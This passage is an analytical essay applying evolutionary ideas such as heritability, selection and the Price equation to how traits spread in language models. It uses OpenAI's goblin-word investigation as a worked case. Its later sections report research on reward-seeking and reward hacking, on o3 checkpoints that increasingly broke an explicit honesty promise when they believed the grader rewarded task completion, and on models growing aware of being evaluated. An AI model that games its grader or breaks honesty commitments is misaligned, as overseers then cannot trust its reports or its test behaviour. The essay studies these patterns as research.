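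Comparing models with random choice exaggerates their likeness, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose them 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. When both were wrong, two independent models would choose the same option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent of the time, close to the Stanford average. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, since good models will agree on an answer that is right but marked wrong. This may partly explain why accurate models share more errors.

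The format of a test can also create a shared pattern. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the remaining structure came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

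Forecasting questions can test for resemblance without using answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. It measured error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. But this measure gives high correlations even for unrelated forecasters. If two forecasters predicted 50 per cent for every event, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the events happened, their errors would correlate at 0.96, because the same outcomes are subtracted from both sets of predictions. The reported correlations therefore can't show how similar the models' judgement is.

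### Descent or convergence

Biologists distinguish similarity due to common descent from convergence, in which separate lineages develop similar traits under similar conditions. The fins of sharks and dolphins are a standard example of convergence. Models can resemble each other because they share weights or a teacher, because they learned from the same human-written text, or because their developers trained them for the same purpose, and testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

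| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Compare the order of hidden units, which shared data cannot align | Zhu and colleagues' 69 related pairs |
| Shared teacher | Train copies of one base on different teachers' answers to the same prompts | Sun and colleagues' two Qwen models |
| Shared pretraining text | Pretrain from new random weights on the same text and on different text | Chang and colleagues' 25 data recipes |
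| Similar training goals | Train unrelated bases for the same goal, with separately written examples, and for a different goal | None of these studies |
| The test itself | Rotate the options, and allow for tempting wrong answers | Ali's 24 models |

Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment gives the best indication of how much the first and third causes matter. Sharing weights increased the similarity between models' patterns of failure much more than sharing data did, but most of the similarity was present even between models that shared neither. All the models had been through the same safety training and faced the same requests, so this similarity could reflect a common training goal, or requests that are hard for almost any model to refuse.

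Similar goals are the hardest cause to isolate, because companies that want the same kind of assistant often use similar data too. Two assistants may both write long, polite answers because human raters reward them or because both learned from ChatGPT's output. If their base models differ but the finished assistants are alike, the likeness arose in later training, though either a shared goal or a common teacher could still have caused it. In Sun and colleagues' study, a classifier told the base versions of Llama and Qwen apart 81.7 per cent of the time and their chat versions 97.8 per cent of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the base models were continuing web pages and the chat models were answering users, but they suggest that developers can pursue similar goals without producing the same style.

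Heritability is a ratio for a stated group of models, so convergence can also lower it. A trait that every company trains for may barely differ between families.

### Missing parents and missing models

Unrecorded parent models distort comparisons between related and unrelated models. If two models labeled unrelated share a hidden ancestor, the unrelated group looks more alike than it should, and the measured effect of ancestry shrinks. A lineage test that correctly detects the shared ancestor would also be scored as a false positive. A researcher who takes the same pair as proof of convergence would overstate how alike independent models become.

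Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 97 per cent for two Llama models known to be related. The researchers knew of no public link between Google's model and Writer's, but an undisclosed connection seems much more likely than convergence. Even a complete set of parent tags would leave out some relationships. For example, Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as unrelated because neither started from the other's weights, although the same company developed both.

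The dataset is a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, so it omits models that developers never uploaded or had already deleted. Developers upload the results they like, which can bias estimates of how often a trait survives fine-tuning. Suppose that 100 people fine-tune the same parent, and a trait survives in 60 of the children. If developers publish 90 per cent of the children that kept the trait and 30 per cent of those that lost it, the public sees 54 with the trait and 12 without, and the trait seems to survive 82 per cent of the time instead of 60. Survival is underestimated for a trait that people want to remove, such as a tendency to refuse requests, because they are more likely to publish the children that lost it.

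Researchers filter the models further when they choose which to study. The *Witness Overlap* team took each family's fine-tuned models in order of downloads, and the Stemma team looked for popular models with good documentation. The published accuracy figures may therefore be too high for obscure, poorly documented models, whose ancestry most needs testing.

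## How training makes a trait more common

When a trait becomes more common from one release to the next, the developer can look for the cause in its own rewards and training data, which outsiders usually cannot see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search in unusual detail and explains why ChatGPT had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

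### The goblin investigation

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. The team was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The account does not give the earlier rate of "goblin" use, and the team was not alarmed by the increases at the time.

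Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of ChatGPT's optional styles. Its system prompt asked for playful language and an enthusiasm for science and philosophy. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5 per cent of responses therefore contained 33.3 per cent of the mentions, and the ratio between the two rates is

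(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins as any other response, on average.

A playful prompt could produce some of that difference without any special training, so the team examined the rewards. With the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

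The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate had doubled from 4 to 8 per cent in Nerdy answers, it would also have roughly doubled in other answers, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI added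 a prompt instruction to limit these mentions, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model.

### What OpenAI inferred

From the measurements above, OpenAI inferred that the Nerdy reward had strengthened the habit, that the habit had then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and that a feedback loop had reinforced it. In this loop, the model's own answers become fine-tuning data, which makes the model more likely to write the same words again.

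The evidence for the first inference is good. The audit compared answers to the same task, so the result cannot come merely from some tasks having both more goblins and higher scores. However, the reward favoured creature words in 76.2 per cent of datasets, and this figure does not measure how strongly it favoured them. OpenAI also did not report training the same model again without the reward, which would have tested the inference directly.

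Use of the words rose in parallel with and without the prompt, as we would expect if the habit had spread. Another reward that favoured whimsical language everywhere could also have caused this, but the audit makes that less likely because only the Nerdy reward stood out. The feedback loop has the weakest support. GPT-5.5's training data contained the words and GPT-5.5 used them more, but the account leaves out how many of those examples earlier models had written and whether GPT-5.5 also inherited the habit through its weights. The fall in March is weak evidence about any of these explanations, because retiring a playful prompt would reduce mentions of goblins whatever had caused them.

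### Selection among answers

In 1970 Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ in some trait, the differences must affect how many offspring each individual leaves, and offspring must resemble their parents. Reinforcement learning roughly meets these conditions if we treat a model's answers as the individuals. The model gives varied answers to the same prompt, training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model's answers resemble those high-scoring answers.

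A reward can reinforce a trait only if the model shows it during training. A reward that favored mentions of goblins would have had no effect on a model that never mentioned them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the same applies to motives, because exploration determines which motives the reward evaluates.

Suppose a model writes 100 playful answers, 20 of them with a creature word, and the developer keeps only those with a reward above a certain threshold as training data for the next model. If 18 of the 20 creature answers and 32 of the other 80 pass, the share of creature answers rises from 20 per cent to 36 per cent (18 of 50). In a breeder's terms, the selected parents are 16 percentage points above the population mean, so S = 16.

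The next model will not copy its examples exactly. Suppose that an answer modelled on a creature answer has a creature word 80 per cent of the time, and an answer modelled on any other has one 5 per cent of the time. The slope between parents and offspring is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, which takes the place of h² in the breeder's equation:

R = h²S = 0.75 × 16 = 12

The rate rises by 12 points, from 20 to 32 per cent. The same arithmetic applies when developers choose among whole training recipes. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models this case by comparing the average trait of the selected recipes with the average over all of them.

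The Price equation splits such a change into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E[*w*Δ*z*] / w̄

*z* is 1 for an answer with a creature word and 0 otherwise, *w* is 1 if the developer keeps the answer and 0 otherwise, and a bar marks an average. Δ*z* is the average *z* of the new answers modelled on an answer, minus that answer's own *z*. The first term is the effect of selection. In the example, the covariance is 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, and dividing by w̄ = 0.5 gives 0.16. The second term is the effect of imperfect transmission, which is 0.36 × (−0.20) + 0.64 × 0.05 = −0.04. The total is again 0.12.

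The two equations agree here because the rate would have stayed at 20 per cent without selection. If the next model also had a more playful system prompt, the extra creature words would appear in the second term of the Price equation, but the breeder's equation would not include them. However, the Price equation is true of any set of parents and offspring, so it cannot predict anything without values for *w* and Δ*z*. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) therefore treats it as a form of accounting rather than a law of how a population changes.

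The covariance can be positive even if the reward takes no notice of the word. Suppose that the Nerdy reward responded only to playfulness, and that playful answers happened to contain more goblins. Goblins would still spread. (Whether they would then have a function is a different matter.)

### How a reward reaches other prompts

In the example, a reward affects only the answers it scores and the answers modelled on them. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one prompt can change its answers to others.

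Let *y* be an answer to an ordinary prompt, with *z* = 1 if it contains a creature word, and let *y*′ be an answer to a Nerdy prompt, with reward *r*. One small step of reinforcement learning on the Nerdy prompt, of size η, changes the rate of creature words under the ordinary prompt by about

η E[(*z*(*y*) − z̄)(*r*(*y*′) − r̄) *K*(*y*, *y*′)], where *K*(*y*, *y*′) = ∇log π(*y*) · ∇log π(*y*′)

The average is over independent pairs of answers, and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer. *K* measures how much a training step that makes *y*′ more likely also makes *y* more likely. If *K* were zero for every pair, the Nerdy reward would have no effect elsewhere. If *K* is larger for two answers that both mention goblins than for other pairs, rewarding mentions of goblins in Nerdy answers also makes them more likely in ordinary answers. Trait spillover in reinforcement learning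 follows from the same inner product of gradients.

This may also explain why the two rates rose by nearly the same factor. If training adds the same amount δ to the log-odds of "goblin" under every prompt, every low rate grows by a factor of about e^δ. OpenAI has not published the measurements that would test this.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Most earlier arguments on the subject were qualitative. The team, which included researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework in several training pipelines. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across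 many environments.

Measurements of this kind would help explain the goblins. At least three things probably affected how common they became: the reward within Nerdy answers, the transfer to other answers, and the creature words in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's account gives the direction of the reward's effect in most datasets, but not the size of any of the three effects.

### Selection of motives

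Much of the interest in this theory comes from reward-seeking, a more worrying trait than a fondness for goblins. A reward-seeking model works out what would score well and does it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A well-known early system learned to steer a racing boat in circles because that earned points. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the system had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

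*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, applies the idea of selection to the causes of an AI's behaviour. It calls these causes cognitive patterns and defines them as computations within the AI that influence its actions (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). Training selects a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes it to be selected. The outcome also depends on the prior, which is how strongly the starting model and the training method favour the pattern before any selection.

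The two components combine much as in Bayesian updating. Suppose answers produced by one pattern are twice as likely to be kept as all others, so each round of training doubles the pattern's odds. A pattern that starts in 1 per cent of answers will then be in the majority after seven rounds, and one that starts in 0.01 per cent after fourteen.

The prior matters most when several motives produce the same behaviour in training. A model might write correct code to help the user, to get a high score, or to avoid being changed. If the code is equally good in each case, the reward cannot favour one motive over another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do as well as possible under selection, and that it is far from certain that any will arise.

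*Physics of RL* turns part of this picture into a toy model with numbers. On each training environment, the model's expected reward is

*R* = *p* · *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *s*₀

where *p* is the probability that it reasons about reward, *s*₁ is its success rate when it does, and *s*₀ is its success rate when it relies on habits specific to that environment. Each of the three is an S-shaped function of a single hidden number, and training moves the hidden numbers in the direction that raises *R*. If all three are equally easy to learn, the pushes on the numbers behind *p* and *s*₀ are

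*p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) and (1 − *p*) · *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)

Suppose that reward-seeking is rare but useful, with *p* = 0.01, *s*₁ = 0.6 and *s*₀ = 0.4. The first push is 0.00198 and the second is 0.2376, which is 120 times as large. The model will therefore improve its local habits long before it often reasons about reward, and by then reward-seeking may no longer have an advantage.

Training on many environments can reverse this. If a tendency to reason about reward carries over fully from one environment to the next, and local habits don't carry over at all, every environment adds to the push on *p*, while each local habit gets a push only from its own environment. With 120 environments like the one above, the two pushes start out equal. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail over local habits. The boundary between the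 two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The toy model and Trait Selection Decomposition therefore both imply that a variety of environments should favour reward-seeking. The behavioral selection model is broader, since it covers any motive, but it gives no such numbers. The toy model's numbers depend on strong assumptions, including that every answer falls into one of two classes and that local habits don't help a model that is reasoning about reward. The outcome also depends heavily on which skills carry over between environments. Arithmetic, for example, is also useful in many environments, and a model that gets better at it may have less need to think about its grader.

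### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks a high score and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how much the model's choices depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

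The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

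On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate to well below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

As a control, Højmark and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints on documents that set two other authorities against each other and did not mention a grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, sensitivity to graders tended to rise during training, while the effect of these other documents changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in fine-tuning. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

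The o3 results come from one training run, and the trend varied from test to test. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the effect when it applied the method to public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to remark that it might be undergoing a test. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, this tendency was almost absent in Olmo 3 during pretraining, rose in supervised fine-tuning, collapsed in preference tuning and rose again in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It roughly doubled between two releases of the 32-billion-parameter model whose only difference was about three more weeks of RLVR.

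Olmo 3 may have trained on too few kinds of environment for reward-seeking to become dominant, as the toy model suggests, or it may have had too little reward-seeking to begin with. The method may also work less well on this model. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote in December 2026 that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. One failed replication cannot refute this, but it makes it hard to treat reward-seeking as an automatic result of reinforcement learning.

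### Where gradient descent differs from selection

Some parts of model development are selection in the ordinary sense. Developers discard low-scoring answers, abandon bad checkpoints and reuse successful recipes. Reinforcement learning can come close to selection. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training changes how often the model uses each reasoning pattern, while the success rates of the patterns stay fairly stable.

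The mathematics of training is similar to that of selection, but not always identical. Under the replicator equation, the standard equation for selection, a trait that appears in a share *p* of answers and raises the average reward by *d* grows at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Some reinforcement learning methods follow this equation. But if a single weight sets the log-odds of the trait, the rate under plain gradient ascent is proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]²*d*. A trait at 1 per cent grows about 25 times more slowly than one at 50 per cent under the replicator equation, and about 640 times more slowly under plain gradient ascent. In the second case, the starting model's habits have a large advantage over rare alternatives, even ones that earn more reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores a similar effect under the name "rich-get-richer".

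Selection among copies can also favour a different behaviour from the one that earns the most reward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a population of copies that must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations the environment rewards the task, and in the other 20 per cent it rewards the rule. Every copy faces the same state, and only those that chose the rewarded action reproduce. If a share *p* of copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

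0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*)

which is highest at *p* = 0.8. If every copy chose the task, the whole population would die out the first time the environment rewarded the rule. Yet the average reward for a single copy is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1. Training one model to maximise its average reward would therefore push it towards always choosing the task, because an unrewarded answer costs it only a small change in its weights.

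New variants also arise differently in training than in biology, where mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful and selection acts on the results. A gradient update changes the weights in a direction that raises the reward, so the new answers already tend towards what scored well. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits each update exactly into a selection term, which reweights variants the model already produces, and a transmission term, which moves the model towards new ones.

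Reinforcement learning can change a model greatly. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not limit how strange the language of a model's written reasoning can become, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In experiments, the strange language appeared when the model was learning reasoning tasks that its base model could not do. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues on similar grounds that reinforcement learning does more than choose among the human-like characters a model learned in pretraining.

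Supervised fine-tuning is the least like selection, because no answers compete. It trains the model to imitate whatever text it receives, so mentions of goblins in that text become more likely whether or not anyone preferred them to the alternatives. Any selection happened earlier, when the text was chosen by a person or on the basis of a reward. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could have made the model mention goblins more often in this way, long after the reward that first favoured them.

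A trait can also spread by chance. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project with 60 reinforcement learning runs, which all started from the same small Qwen model and used the same prompts in the same order. The model rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and the rating was the reward. Half the runs used one wording of the rating request and half used another, but even models trained with the same wording developed different characters. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. Because each model set its own reward, an early chance difference could change what it rewarded later. By contrast, if a reward consistently favours a trait, the trait should become more common in most runs with new seeds.

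## Whether an inherited trait has a function

The goblin habit spread while a reward favoured it, whereas the owl preference in Vo and colleagues' experiment passed through ten generations of students although nothing rewarded it. This difference may mean that the goblin habit had a function and the owl preference had none, depending on how function is defined. Some theories in the philosophy of biology define a trait's function by its history, and others by what the trait does now or by what somebody wants it for.

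### Functions from past effects

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explains both facts by history. Earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, and hearts exist today partly for that reason. An effect that explains a trait's presence in this way is called a selected effect.

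Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (2022, first published in 1991) defends almost the same theory, in which a trait's function is the effect natural selection selected it for. Neander aims to analyse what biologists mean by "function". Millikan's definition is more like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which describes what water turned out to be, whatever people mean by the word. This makes Millikan's version easier to extend to language models, which biologists' usage does not cover.

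Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, sets out Millikan's full definition. In simplified form, a trait with character C has the function F if:

1. some of the trait's ancestors did F;
2. in a group that included those ancestors and rivals without C, having C went with doing F, partly because C caused F; and
3. this correlation helps to explain why the trait exists now.

The ancestors must belong to a family linked by reproduction. One thing is a reproduction of another if it resembles the other in some respect because of it, and would have differed in that respect if the other had. A photocopy is a reproduction of its original, but a person's left arm is not a reproduction of a parent's, because a parent who lost an arm in childhood would still have children with two. Arms do form a family, but indirectly, because the genes that produce them are reproductions.

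Millikan requires that a reproduction depend on its original, so that a difference in the original would have made a difference in the copy. Copying a model's weights clearly meets this requirement. In this respect weights resemble genes, and behavioural traits resemble arms or hearts. Re-running the training does not reproduce the first model, because the second would have come out the same even if the first had been damaged. Distillation can reproduce a trait without passing on any weights. In the owl experiment, students whose teacher had no favourite animal did not acquire the preference for owls, so the students' trait depended on the teacher's.

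Most inherited traits of models therefore belong to a reproduced family. Conditions 2 and 3 are harder to meet because they require rivals that lacked the trait and a difference in success that the trait helped cause.

Under a definition based on history, a trait can fail to perform its function. If a prompt persuades a chatbot to give dangerous advice, its trained tendency to refuse has malfunctioned. The definition also implies, oddly, that if molecules came together by chance to form your exact double, the double's heart would have no function. Millikan accepts this. A file of random numbers that happened to match a chatbot's weights would likewise produce the same refusals, but those refusals would have no selected-effect function.

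### Selection of a trait and selection for it

*Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller, 1998) uses polar bears' coats, which are both warm and heavy, to explain the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait. Bears with these coats left more offspring because of the warmth, not the weight, so there was selection *for* warm coats but only selection *of* heavy ones. The coat's function is therefore to keep the bear warm, and its weight is a by-product.

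The goblins could be a by-product in the same way. Suppose a grader gives playful answers 8 points and plain answers 4, whether or not they mention goblins. If 80 per cent of the answers with goblins are playful, they average 7.2 points. If 40 per cent of the other answers are playful, those average 5.6. An audit would then find that answers with goblins tended to score higher, even though the grader gave no points for mentioning goblins.

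A developer could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged, and rescoring the answers. If the scores stayed the same, the goblins were a by-product. If the scores fell, the goblins had helped, either by making the answers more playful or because the grader reacted to the word itself. Adding goblins to dull answers could help distinguish these two explanations. OpenAI's published comparison of answers with and without the words cannot show whether the goblins helped or were a by-product.

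Selection also requires that the rivals face the same conditions. Buller points out that lifting a chair does not show that you are stronger than me if I failed to lift an identical one bolted to the floor. OpenAI's audit met this requirement by comparing answers to the same task.

A gene in fruit flies called the segregation distorter raises another difficulty. In males with one copy of the gene, it disrupts the development of sperm that lack it, so it ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die young. Disrupting sperm production explains why the gene survives, but biologists do not call this its function. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore requires a functional trait to contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it. Buller calls this version the strong theory.

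In models, it is not obvious what counts as the larger system. It could be a single answer, with fitness being the answer's chance of being reinforced, in which case anything that raises the score contributes. If the larger system is the model as a product, a word that fools the grader but annoys users is more like the segregation distorter. Anyone who attributes a function to a trait on the strong theory has to say which system they mean.

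### Functions without rivals or copying

Selection requires variation, but some useful traits may never have varied. Buller imagines an inherited trait that helps an animal produce eggs or sperm, in a species where no mutation ever produced an alternative. This trait was never selected for, so on the strong theory it has no function. Buller prefers a weaker theory, which requires only that the trait is hereditary and that it contributed to the fitness of the animal's ancestors by producing the effect in question.

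Suppose a developer compares ten checkpoints that all refuse the most dangerous requests, and releases the one that writes the best code. Refusal made no difference to which of the ten was released. But if the developer would have rejected any checkpoint that did not refuse, refusal contributed to the release and to all the copies that followed. On the weaker theory, this is enough to give refusal a function. On the strong theory, the function would have to come from an earlier stage, when some answers were refusals or some models refused, and others did not.

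In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) drops a different condition, that the trait must be copied. He argues that a trait can also acquire a function if something it does made it last longer than its rivals in the same population. His main examples are synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Suppose the sight of a crab activates a cell in an octopus's brain that is connected to two others, one that causes attack and one that causes retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the connection that caused the attack. The surviving connection then has the function of making the octopus retreat from crabs, although neither connection has reproduced.

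Garson argues that people accept the selected-effects theory for three reasons. It separates functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's ability to hold up glasses. It lets a function explain why a trait exists, and it allows for malfunction. His broader theory does all of this too, so he considers the requirement of copying arbitrary.

This theory fits the inside of a neural network better than Millikan's does, because weights change in place during training rather than reproducing. Reinforcement learning that strengthens one disposition over another resembles learning by trial and error, which both philosophers accept as a source of functions. Millikan describes such learning as copying behaviour, while Garson thinks it may be better described as retaining a disposition. The theories would differ more clearly over pruning, in which a developer removes the parts of a network that contribute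 least. The remaining parts were kept over others because of what they do, but they were not copied.

The standard objection is that soft rocks on a beach wear away sooner than hard ones, but nobody thinks the hardness of the remaining rocks has a function. Garson replies that the competing items must belong to a population, a condition meant to exclude such cases. Roloff argues that nobody has yet defined a population in a way that does this. The objection is relevant to models, many of whose traits survive fine-tuning simply because the new data do not affect them. Even on Garson's theory, such a trait has no function unless something it did helped it persist.

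### Functions in the present

Freshwater protozoans, which are single-celled organisms, have a part called the contractile vacuole that pumps out excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although they have no excess water to remove. Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), takes this as a sign that a part's effects do not explain its presence. On his theory, a part's function explains a capacity of the system that contains it. A pigeon's wings would still have the function of enabling it to fly even if flying no longer helped pigeons survive.

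Researchers can look for such causal-role functions in a model without knowing how it was trained. König and colleagues made models refuse less often by steering them away from an internal refusal direction, which is evidence that this direction contributes to the capacity to refuse. But almost any effect contributes to some capacity. Heartbeats contribute to the body's capacity to make sound, and a cognitive bias contributes to a model's capacity to make biased choices. Researchers therefore have to choose which capacities are worth explaining, with little guidance from the theory.

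Millikan regards causal roles as useful but different from purposes. Clouds have a role in the water cycle, but they are not *for* making rain. A faulty can opener that cannot open cans, and never has, still has the function of opening them. In a later paper, *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan also attributes causal-role functions to exaptations, which have acquired a new use, and to useful spandrels, which began as by-products. If OpenAI began using the goblins to recognise ChatGPT's writing on the web, they would gain a causal role unrelated to why they spread.

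The can opener also illustrates functions that come from a maker's intentions, which Millikan calls derived functions. An object made to do F has the function F even if it is the first of its kind, because the intention that produced it already has a function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a paper for a European philosophy and psychology conference, argues that AI researchers should set history aside altogether and use "deployment functions" instead. An AI system has such a function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and a component has one if it contributes to that purpose.

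Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers do not know what most of these components do and so cannot have intentions about them. The conference paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates. The Romans wanted durable concrete and knew nothing about the plates, but the minerals still served that purpose.

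The paper's best argument is that researchers who study a model's internals usually want to know how its parts contribute to its present use, which may differ from what training rewarded. A chatbot may have learned mainly by predicting text, while its users want correct answers. But deployment functions change with the user. If a company uses one copy of a model to answer customers and a fraudster uses another to deceive them, the same component may have different deployment functions in the two copies, although its selected-effect function would be the same in both because they share a history.

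### Whether functions explain why traits exist

An important argument for the selected-effects theory is that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* (2022), object that this is true only in simple cases. Suppose zebras' stripes deter biting flies. If the flies never change, this explains why stripes spread. But suppose the flies evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common. Stripes then protect zebras only while most animals in the area have plain coats, so stripes spread because they were rare. The theory gives stripes the same function in both cases, deterring flies, and so omits their rarity, which is the most important part of the explanation in the second case.

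Their real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches fight for nest holes, while black-headed finches avoid fights and put more effort into raising their young. The standard model is the Hawk–Dove game. Two hawks that meet over a prize worth *V* fight, at a cost of *C* to the loser, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves share it. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, the two types do equally well when

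*p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* = (1 − *p*)*V*/2

which gives *p* = *V*/*C*. With a prize worth 1 and a cost of 4, a quarter of the birds are hawks and both types average 0.375. About a quarter of wild Gouldian finches have red heads. The function of their aggression is to win nest holes, but this alone does not explain why the share is a quarter and not all or none.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function is only ever part of the explanation. Even in simple cases, a biologist also needs to know which alternatives existed and how the trait was inherited. The function is still indispensable, because understanding why there are red-headed finches requires knowing that aggression wins nest holes. For Okasha, it is enough that a complete history determines the function, even if the history cannot be inferred from the function. Okasha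 agrees that the theory has difficulty when a population never reaches a stable balance.

This reply seems right, but it makes the theory's claim more modest. *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* asks why selected effects should have a special status if many other factors are just as necessary to the explanation, and finds none of three answers satisfactory. Shea (2022), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, gives a more limited reason for singling them out. In his theory of how internal states represent things, functions identify the outcomes that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised, and do not have to explain how common a trait is.

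The same limits apply to models. Suppose a reward favours originality, so that mentioning goblins earns points only while it is unusual. The function of these mentions might be to make answers seem fresh. This would help to explain why the model mentions goblins at all, but to explain why the mentions levelled off at 5 per cent of answers, a developer would also need to know how the reward changed as they became more common.

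### Functions from a model's training

Philosophers have applied these theories to AI mostly to ask whether a model's internal states represent the world. On many theories of representation, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models meet both conditions, because training is a form of selection that stabilises useful internal states.

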